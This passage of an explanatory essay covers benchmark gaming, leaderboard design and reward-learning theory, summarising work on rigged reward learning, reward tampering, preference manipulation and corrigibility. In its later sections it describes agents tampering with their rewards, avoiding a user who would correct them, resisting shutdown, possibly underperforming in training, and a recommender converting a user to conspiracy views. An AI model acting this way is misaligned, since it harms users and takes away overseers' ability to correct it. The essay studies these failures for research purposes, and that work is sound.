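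The Ladder's error is provably at most of the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3) after *k* submissions on *n* questions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of *k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can multiply the ordinary error by 10 but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 26 percent. The drawback is that most participants learn only that they haven't improved enough. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), extra accounts weaken the protection, because the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

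Deliberate attacks are the main reason to use the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt applied it to submissions from a real Kaggle contest, its ranking was very close to Kaggle's, because the contestants had done little overfitting.

### Practising for the test

Limiting feedback doesn't stop a developer from training a model for the test. If a benchmark contains multiple-choice science questions, the developer can write thousands of similar ones and train the model on them. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, distinguish this kind of training from contamination because the model never sees the test itself. This kind of training is hard to detect, and benchmark rules often don't forbid it.

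In their model, each developer has a system of some underlying quality and can pay for practice that raises its score. They prove that the contest generally has no equilibrium. If a weaker developer practises enough to overtake a stronger one, the stronger one practises enough to get back in front, and the weaker one, with no hope of winning, stops spending. The stronger one then no longer needs its practice, but if it cuts back, the weaker one can overtake it again.

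Their remedy is for the evaluator to give every model the same practice before testing it. Practice has diminishing returns, so any extra practice a developer has given a model in private then has little effect. In a case study with five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the evaluator's practice took 3,000 training steps, and a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking.

This lets the benchmark stay public and fixed, and under mild conditions it ranks the models by their underlying quality. But the evaluator must be able to train the models, and companies that keep their models secret may not allow this. Developers still have no reason to improve at anything the benchmark leaves out.

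### A game about what the test might ask

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, study how an evaluator could reward those missing skills, which are the benchmark version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's unmeasured tasks. The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task people need, weighted by importance, but knows only some of these tasks. The developer may know others from its own private tests. They play a game in three steps:

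1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and turn the results into a score.
2. The developer trains the model that it expects to score best.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks, possibly at random, and publishes the score.

Suppose four kinds of task matter equally: English, coding, Swahili and law. The evaluator has tasks only for English and coding. A model's performance on each kind is the square root of the share of training effort spent on it.

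| What the developer expects | Effort on English, coding, Swahili, law | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| A published test of English and coding | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.35 |
| One hidden task, with chances of 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent | 47%, 47%, 3%, 3% | 0.43 |
| One hidden task, with equal chances | 25% each | 0.50 |

When the test is published, the developer neglects Swahili and law. Truong and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the evaluator doesn't know every task, then for any scoring rule that uses a fixed, published set of tasks, there is a possible world in which the best-scoring model isn't the best for society. They construct such a world by taking a model that doesn't get the top score and adding a task at which it excels, important enough to outweigh all the others. The proof shows that no fixed, published set is safe in every case, but it doesn't show how much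 is lost with real benchmarks. The loss could be small if training for the published tasks also improves the untested skills.

An ignorant forecaster could pass an announced test by choosing forecasts at random, but here the evaluator makes the random choice and hides it from the developer. If the evaluator will draw a single task, the developer does best by maximising its average performance over the tasks it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. In the last two rows of the table, the developer works on Swahili because it doesn't know that the evaluator still has only English and coding tasks.

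Truong and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best possible model is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' real importance. *B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move for the two to match. In the table's middle row the distance is 0.3, so the bound is 1.2*B*. This is uninformative, because no model can be more than *B* worse than the best. The actual loss in that row is 0.07.

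The method therefore works only if the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. A developer that correctly guesses the evaluator's blind spots will ignore them, even if the draw is random.

### What each test gives away

Developers can learn those blind spots by watching what comes up. Suppose the evaluator draws *k* tasks in every round and reveals them afterwards, always using the same distribution. Truong and colleagues bound the loss after *t* rounds by

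4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + |F|),

where |F| is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks and one task a round, the bound is 4*B* × 25/425, or 0.24*B*, after 25 rounds.

Drawing more tasks gives a more precise score but reveals more. The table assumes that the evaluator knows 90 of the 400 tasks and that a model's scores on them have a standard deviation of 40 points.

| Tasks per round | Typical error of the score | Bound after 25 rounds | Round in which the bound first exceeds *B* |
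|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 0.24*B* | 134 |
| 4 | 20 points | 0.80*B* | 34 |
| 16 | 9 points | 2.00*B* | 9 |

Once the bound exceeds *B*, it gives no information about the loss. With 16 tasks a round, this has happened by round 9, although the real loss may still be small.

Developers might also learn faster than the formula allows. Its proof assumes that the developer starts with correct beliefs about importance and holds them as firmly as if they rested on 400 earlier observations. With only 40, the bound after 25 single-task rounds would be 1.5*B* instead of 0.24*B*. The proof also assumes that the developer learns about each task separately, but in the example with four kinds of task, a developer could group tasks by kind. If all four kinds were equally likely, ten draws would miss both Swahili and law only about once in a thousand times, so a developer that saw neither would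 soon stop working on them.

Monthly updates like LiveBench's don't prevent this if the new questions keep coming from the same kinds of task.

### Correcting the choice of tasks

An evaluator can restore the incentive by changing the kinds of task it draws. In Truong and colleagues' model, the evaluator discovers one neglected area each round and is more likely to notice larger gaps. It then moves a share *ρ* of the test's weight towards tasks in that area. In practice, it might find gaps through users' complaints or by checking whether the test covers enough languages and types of reasoning.

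The test's original bias shrinks by a share *ρ* each round, so with *ρ* = 0.1 about 7 percent of it remains after 25 rounds. Some error persists because each correction covers a rough area instead of matching real importance. The developer keeps studying the test, but lessons from early rounds go out of date.

To test this, Truong and colleagues estimated eight underlying skills from the pattern of right and wrong answers that 48 AI models gave to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a public test of knowledge and reasoning. They then simulated a developer that had to divide a fixed capacity among these skills. The evaluator knew 90 of the 400 tasks, and those 90 used only four of the skills.

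In a single round, publishing more of the 90 tasks didn't solve the problem, because none of them used the other four skills. A hidden draw of tasks led to nearly the best possible model if the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks to train on. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. With *ρ* at 0.1 or 0.2, the loss rose and then fell.

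The total loss over the 200 rounds ranged from under 0.1 to more than 7.8, depending on the settings. Even 7.8 averages only about 0.04 a round, on a scale where 1 is the maximum performance. The theorem's allowance for imprecise corrections was about 0.4 a round in one setting, so it guarantees little there. The worst results came from drawing many tasks and correcting slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

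They also derive a formula for how many tasks to draw per round. The formula gave about 10 tasks when *ρ* was 0.01 and 12 when it was 0.1, while the best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34. Drawing 12 instead of 34 made little difference, because a wide range of choices did almost equally well. But the simulated developer behaved as the theory assumes, so these results can't show whether real companies would train more broadly in response to a hidden test.

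### Uncertainty and risk

The idea of hiding what will be scored is older than AI. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace it to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the exam would cover. Their own model relies instead on the agent's dislike of risk.

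An employer wants balanced work on two tasks, but only the worker knows which one she finds easier. If both tasks pay $2 a unit, she spends all her time on the easier one. Suppose the employer instead tells her that a coin toss after the work is done will decide which task pays $3 a unit and which pays $1. Ten units of a single task then earn either $30 or $10, while five of each earn $20 for certain. If her satisfaction from money rises with the square root of the amount, the gamble is worth $18.66 to her. She therefore balances her work unless specialising saves her effort that she values at more than $1.34.

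The coin toss makes the job riskier, so the employer must pay the worker more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier for her, if she hardly minds risk, or if the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. Hiding the weights is better if, for example, she only slightly prefers one task.

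This reason for balance wouldn't apply to an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises expected reward regardless of risk. The developer in Truong and colleagues' game is also indifferent to risk, and trains broadly only because of what it believes might come up.

### Adding the tasks that models fail

Some evaluators renew a benchmark by collecting examples that current models get wrong. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses how much this improves models trained on the growing collection. In each round, developers build a model with an error rate of at most *ε* on the current examples. People then find the cases it gets wrong and add them to the collection.

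If the starting examples are representative enough, three rounds reduce the error to the order of *ε*², or about 0.25 percent when *ε* is 5 percent. The three models tend to make different mistakes, and a majority vote among them is wrong only where at least two of them fail. But Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds may bring no more progress, however the benchmark weights its examples. As failures accumulate, each batch becomes a smaller part of the whole. With 20 equal batches, a model can fail one completely and still have an error rate of 5 percent.

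Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. No model can reliably match an arbitrary answer, so people who select tasks by failure keep adding the same faulty examples until these make up a large part of the benchmark. OpenAI's audit illustrates this danger, as it examined tasks that a model often failed and found that most of them were faulty.

A more elaborate design runs the three-round process three times and combines the results. This reduces the error to the order of *ε*³ but takes nine rounds of collection. Shirali and colleagues also simulated the simple design on one set of images and one of sentence pairs. In both, the error levelled off above zero, even though a perfect model existed. Although these results concern benchmarks that also serve as training data, they suggest that an evaluator should choose new tasks for their importance, as in Truong and colleagues' correction, and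 not only because models fail them.

### What renewal and secrecy cost

Changing the tasks makes old scores hard to interpret. In October 2026, the software company Cognition updated its coding benchmark with stricter grading and larger tasks from more projects. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives six models' scores on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
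|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

There is no simple way to convert scores from the old version to the new one. SWE-2 was three points ahead of Muse Wonder on the old version and slightly behind it on the new one, so an earlier model's old score isn't enough to tell how it would do now. Scores may have fallen because developers had practised for the old tasks, but harder tasks and stricter grading would lower scores anyway, and might affect some models more than others.

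An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by keeping some old tasks secret and including them in every version, as Ofqual does with its National Reference Test. If a model's score fell only on the new tasks, the new tasks would probably be harder. Keeping tasks secret is more difficult with AI than with pupils. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers. The developer could store them, so a task may not stay secret after its first use.

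Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. OpenAI could find the faults in both coding benchmarks because it could read the tasks, the tests and the original fixes. With a private benchmark, the public has to trust the organisation that runs it, which may sell services to the companies it ranks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks.

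*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* recommends keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, already works this way. This is a sensible way to guard against leaked questions, but it gives up some of the benefit of a random draw, because developers can learn from a detailed public description which skills the test covers and therefore which ones they can neglect. The evaluator could reduce this problem by describing the test in broad terms, but that would make the test harder for others to judge.

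Writing and checking tasks also takes a lot of work. To produce the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and serious faults still got through. HELM, a public benchmark collection at Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while researchers elsewhere were producing hundreds a year. AI can do some of the checking. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a process that relied mainly on AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. OpenAI nevertheless wants experienced software developers to write the next benchmarks specifically for testing models, instead of adapting tasks from old projects.

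## When the agent can influence how its criterion changes

Revising a criterion works best when the agent can't interfere with the revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed this in their guarantee for updated proxies, but an agent that learns well may find that interfering benefits it. While the criterion for its score is still unsettled, the agent can raise that score by doing the task better or by getting an easier criterion adopted.

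### Learning a goal while pursuing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child can manipulate this process depends on what the parents would say.

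| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

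A learning process is uninfluenceable if the criterion depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change, so that the agent can only discover what it is. Formally, there must be a rule that gives the probability of each reward function *R* in each possible world, such that after any complete history *h* of actions and observations,

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | world) × P(world | *h*).

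In the first row, the parents' shared opinion is such a fact, and asking either of them reveals it.

A process is riggable if the agent's actions can shift, in expectation, which criterion it ends up with. Let *e*(*h*) be the average of the possible reward functions after history *h*, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the sum

Σ P(*h* | policy) × *e*(*h*)

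is the same for every policy. In the third row it isn't, because the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

In the middle row, the child expects the same answer from either parent, so the child has no way to favour banking. But if the mother would in fact say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines the career without the child knowing it, and no fact about the world makes either career the right one.

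An agent can exploit this kind of process too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function is meant to reward a win for its own side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions. Each still has a 50 percent chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

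Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse is nearly true. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour, although constructing it may require adding more possible worlds. In the table's middle row, the construction gives the child a goal of 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor if both parents would say banker, 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker if both would say doctor, and 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor if they disagree. When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the two corresponding goals average to exactly 1 × banker.

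The theorem also shows a limit of these definitions. Since the chess process is unriggable, some uninfluenceable process leads to the same behaviour, including the swap. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process learns about something real, but that may not be what the evaluator cares about. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, raises a simpler objection. If the reward function always measures how much a human teacher smiles, the agent can't rig it, because it never changes. The agent still has a reason to drug the teacher, so preventing it from influencing the choice of criterion doesn't prevent it from gaming that criterion.

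Riggable processes can lead to wasteful behaviour. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses one point by either career's standard. The child still asks her, because a reward of 9 as a banker is higher than 1 as a doctor, even though asking the father would have given a better result by both standards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal policy waste reward in this way.

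Even a process that looks careful can be riggable. The post imagines an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. It plans to work out which guard is honest, ask that guard, and accept the answer once it is certain. If death would be easier to provide and the AI becomes almost certain that the honest guard will say "cake", it does better to stop investigating or to force the guard to say "death".

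### What the agent would have learned

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the criterion on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour can write its own and put it there. If the agent is told instead to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by changing the contents. This method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but it requires the agent to predict what would have happened under the default policy.

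The experiment testing this idea uses a small grid where the agent can walk to either parent to ask which career is right, or to some money or a stethoscope. The money is worth 10 if the right career is banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 if it is doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. The father is closer than the mother. If an ordinary agent asks neither parent, its reward function is halfway between those for the two careers. For the counterfactual agent, the right career is the one the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her. That answer is also used to calculate the ordinary agent's true score in the table.

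| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its own score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and acts on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

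In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but it has to make the trip because its reward function changes only when it hears her answer. In the second row, it avoids asking a question whose answer it knows, because half of a banker's reward is more than a doctor's full reward.

The third row is weaker evidence for the remedy. The ordinary agent's true score is low only because the experiment treats the mother's answer as correct. If the designers had chosen a default policy of visiting the father, asking him would have been right. The second row doesn't depend on this choice, because both parents give the same answer.

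### Holding back to keep targets low

An agent can also influence its criterion through its own results. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, describes an early example from Soviet planning. If a factory met its target, planners raised the target for later years, which gave its manager less reason to make an effort. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, models a manager who weighs the reward for better results now against higher targets later. Economists call the resulting loss of effort the ratchet effect.

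Suppose a manager earns $1 for every unit above the target, and each year the planner closes half the gap between the target and the factory's output. An extra unit earns her $1 this year but raises the target by half a unit next year, a quarter of a unit the year after, and so on. If she values each year's money 10 percent less than the previous year's, her future losses add up to 82 cents, so the extra unit is worth only 18 cents to her. If it takes 50 cents' worth of effort to produce, she would make it under a fixed target but not under this one.

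The planner could restore the full incentive by promising never to change the target. But past output is evidence of what the factory can do, and a target set without that evidence may be far too easy or too hard.

Experiments have found that people hold back in this way. Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, paid people per unit of output on a real task and found strong evidence that they restricted their output. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, also found substantial ratchet effects, but labour market competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. If competition affects AI developers similarly, a benchmark that drops its easiest tasks gives them little reason to hold back, because they would immediately lose their place on the leaderboard with a weak result.

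Rising targets don't prove that anyone is holding back. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) used nine annual surveys of managers and executives and found strong evidence that their targets rose after good performance. But it rejected the ratchet effect for this group, based on a test of whether good performance leads managers to find their later targets harder. A higher target doesn't penalize a manager who has also become better at meeting it.

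AI systems may likewise underperform during training to avoid being changed by it, but UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* treats whether this happens in practice as an open question.

### When the criterion is someone's preferences

Many AI systems get their criterion from users' clicks, ratings or stated wishes. Such a system can improve its score by changing what users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly because of what the AI does.

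In their central example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he rates the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is positive by the third recommendation. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected at the start.

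Using Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, it would try to convert him back. Retraining the system on his new preferences may not help, because by then he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he was.

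They compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count and find a problem with each.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Those the person ends up with | Rewards any manipulation the person later approves of |
| Those the person starts with | Can lock them in or make the person unhappy |
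| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person develop better ones, and can still reward influence |
| Those at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the AI unable to do much |
| Those at this moment, ignoring all future effects | Still allows quick manipulation, and makes the AI less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which set is correct |
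| Every set the person could come to have, with the AI acting only if none of them would prefer inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

Training language models on human ratings partly resembles the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or misled them.

Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem. It makes some manipulation impossible and removes the incentive for some, as it would with Bob. But clickbait earns reward immediately, and a system that plans further ahead might avoid it because it erodes users' trust. Carroll and colleagues also consider cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the AI can cause a permanent change from one to the other. They prove that if the long-run average reward can be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, an AI that plans far enough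 ahead will always cause the change.

The examples are tiny and show only that each approach can fail, not how often it would. In them, the designer knows exactly what people want and how their wants will change. This strengthens the conclusion, because it means better data about Bob wouldn't settle which version of him the recommender should serve. Some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to influence people, so forbidding all influence would often defeat their purpose.

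### Judging changes by the current criterion

One proposal is to make the agent evaluate every possible future by its current criterion. The recommender would then gain nothing by converting Bob, because it would still score later recommendations by the preferences he has now. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this approach as a defence against reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward.

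In one example, an agent in a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward settings itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets both rocks and diamonds to earn a point, then collects both.

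An agent that uses its current reward function has no reason to do this, because the new settings wouldn't make the result better by its present standard. But its behaviour towards the user depends on how it predicts its own future actions. Suppose it has ten turns, earns one point for each turn it spends collecting rocks, and would lose two turns by walking around the user.

- **If it takes the correction into account:** It predicts that passing the user will make it switch to diamonds, which are worth nothing by its current standard. Walking around the user is worth 8 points, so it avoids the user and collects rocks.
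- **If it ignores the correction:** It plans as though it will go on collecting rocks whatever happens. The direct route past the user seems to be worth 10 points, so it takes that route. The user corrects the reward function, and the agent collects diamonds.

The first agent protects its criterion from tampering, and for the same reason it avoids the person who would correct it. The second accepts correction but has no reason to prevent accidental or malicious changes. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between them depends on whether protecting the criterion from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Designers could make this choice without realising it when they choose a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes, while some versions of SARSA, a similar algorithm that learns from the agent's actual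 next action, may anticipate them.

Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. But if people can inspect the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Protecting the reward function also doesn't protect the information it receives. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera.

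### Testing the idea in experiments

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turn this proposal into a training method. The agent first learns from a set of experiences that contain no gaming, which gives it a model of the reward and an estimate of how much reward will follow each action. After that, whenever it receives a reward that differs enough from the model's prediction, the method does the following:

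1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It scores both copies' behaviour using the agent's current reward model and estimates.
3. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

It has to train the copies for a while because a single training step barely changes their behaviour. In ordinary training, an agent's estimates already favour the exploit by the time its behaviour changes.

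If every score is within *ε* of the true value, a copy trained on an experience the method keeps is at most 2*ε* worse than the other copy. The method also never rejects an experience that would make the copy more than 2*ε* better. For example, with errors of up to 3 points, a trained copy with a true value of 50 and another copy with a true value of 56 could both score 53. If the trained copy's true value were below 50, it would score below 53 and lose the comparison.

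Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid tasks and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. In their version of the rocks and diamonds task, the agent could flip a switch that changed the reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Agents without the method gamed the reward, while agents with it performed about as well on the true objective as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks. The method can also accept unexpected rewards. In a variant of a box-moving task, it accepted every experience of an unexpected 5-point bonus that didn't conflict with the goal.

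In the box task, agents that skipped the initial training gamed the reward just as they would have without the safeguard. 300 steps of initial training were enough to prevent gaming in all ten runs. The checks made training the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

Much of the protection came from having a good reward model and keeping it fixed. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the model after the initial training and dropped the checks, the agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The checks helped most in a task where the shortest route crosses a forbidden square and the agent loses points for crossing that square only if a supervisor is present. In that task, the agents with checks matched those trained on the true reward, while nine of the ten runs with a frozen model did worse than the worst true-reward run.

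They also considered the usual alternative of penalising an agent for moving away from a safe policy. For each run of the grid tasks, they looked for a penalty that would rank the best policy above both the safe policy and the gaming one. They found no such penalty in any run of the rocks and diamonds task, because a penalty strong enough to rule out gaming also ruled out the improvement over the safe policy.

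The method can't correct a criterion that was wrong from the start. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't stop the CoastRunners boat from circling the lagoon if the reward model had already learned to reward hitting the targets.

The same check could block a legitimate correction. Suppose an agent's early experiences had taught it to value rocks, and the user then began to reward diamonds. The copy trained on the new reward would collect diamonds, and the agent, using its current estimates, would score that copy below the one that collected rocks. The method would then discard the evidence that the user had changed the reward. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that poor initial estimates can entrench bad preferences, but none of their seven main tasks includes a correction that the agent would score badly under its current criterion.

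### Telling correction from tampering

An agent that judges changes by its current criterion can't easily tell tampering from correction, since both may lead to behaviour that scores badly under that criterion. Uninfluenceable learning seems to avoid this problem. If the agent aims to serve the user's real wishes and treats what the user says as evidence about them, a correction is useful information. In Everitt and colleagues' example, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. It would also ignore a message from a source it knew to be unreliable.

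But the designer has to specify in advance how the user's statements relate to the user's wishes. If that specification is wrong, the agent may treat a real correction as uninformative. The agent may also seek information too aggressively, and Everitt and colleagues note that it could interrogate the user by force.

The counterfactual remedy has a more specific weakness. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. The power company in the earlier example learned from a blackout that its agent had loosened the safety thresholds. Under a cautious default policy, there would have been no blackout and so no correction, which means the agent could disregard the company's new instructions. The remedy can therefore discard what an evaluator learns by watching the agent, and such learning is one of the main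 reasons to revise a criterion.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn the user's wishes by an uninfluenceable process but would ignore the possibility of someone changing that process. If the process went wrong, the user could replace it without resistance. This gives up some protection, because the agent wouldn't resist anyone else's changes either. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

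When a criterion is still a rough proxy, being able to correct it seems more valuable than having the agent help guard it. The evaluator would then have to control who can change the criterion and record every change.

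## Whether an evolving criterion must rest on a fixed one

An evaluator who accepts corrections to a criterion still needs a way to decide which corrections are right. Suppose a company scores a coding agent by the share of tests it passes, and adds a test whenever a user reports a fault. The rule for adding tests stays the same as the tests change, so anyone who knew the full history of programs and fault reports could use the rule to work out the score at any point. The evolving criterion is therefore also a fixed function from histories to scores, and an agent could game it by making faults hard to report.

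Even if the company lets a committee revise the rule, the committee has some way of reaching decisions. If the history includes everything its members read and say, the score is still a function of the history. Adding a second committee to supervise the first would only repeat the problem.

In this form, the argument proves little, because any process is a function of its history if that history includes everything. Nobody can write down today how Ofqual's examiners will judge scripts in ten years' time, so no pupil can optimise against that function. It is harder to say what makes a revision an improvement. If an exam board starts rewarding clear explanation instead of speed, each mark scheme favours its own winners. To show that the new scheme is better, the board has to compare both with something else, and people disagree about what that could be.

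### An objective that is fixed but unknown

On one view, the true objective never changes, and only the agent's estimate of it does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. Both get the same reward, which depends on a number θ that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and learns from what the human does. The robot always has "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person rather than to want coffee for itself.

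In their main example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Two paperclips are worth slightly more to the human than one of each. But if the robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely and sees her make two paperclips, it will infer that θ is between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average. It will then make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, which are worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

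Here, a new estimate is an improvement if acting on it gives the human more of what θ measures. The robot also has a reason to accept correction. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains this with an example from Stuart Russell, who helped propose the game. An AI assistant is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice will say yes, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proved in 2017 that an uncertain agent never expects to lose by deferring like this, as long as the human answers rationally.

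Neth objects that the agent may not trust the answer. If Alice's reply is misleading with probability *ε*, asking is worth 18 − 26*ε*, so the assistant should ask unless *ε* is above about 31 percent. A more confident assistant has less reason to defer. If it puts the value between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*, so an error rate of just over 1.2 percent is enough to make it book without asking.

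Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, takes this further. An agent that expects to learn the objective by watching people may prefer to avoid being switched off so that it can finish learning and then optimise what it has learned. If no evidence can resolve its remaining uncertainty, the agent averages over it and acts as though it had a constant objective. It will also resist changes to the assumptions it learns from. This does no harm if those assumptions lead to the right objective, since nobody would then need to correct the agent. But the assumptions still have to be right, even if the agent is made uncertain about its objective.

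Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which they are wrong. A robot has a 10 percent chance of a sign error in its reward formula, but it doesn't consider this possibility. In half of those cases, the error leads it to do something worth -50 to the human, whatever she tells it. No outcome is worth more than 2 to her, so her expected value is negative. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Programming the robot to shut down on command, whatever it believes, raises her expected value to 0.9. But this fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

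A designer has to assume something about how people pursue what they want, and observation alone can't supply that assumption. A man who loses every game of chess may want to win but play badly, or he may want to lose and be good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person turns wishes into actions. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because for any explanation in which a person pursues a goal with certain biases, there is a similarly simple one in which the person has the opposite goal and acts against it.

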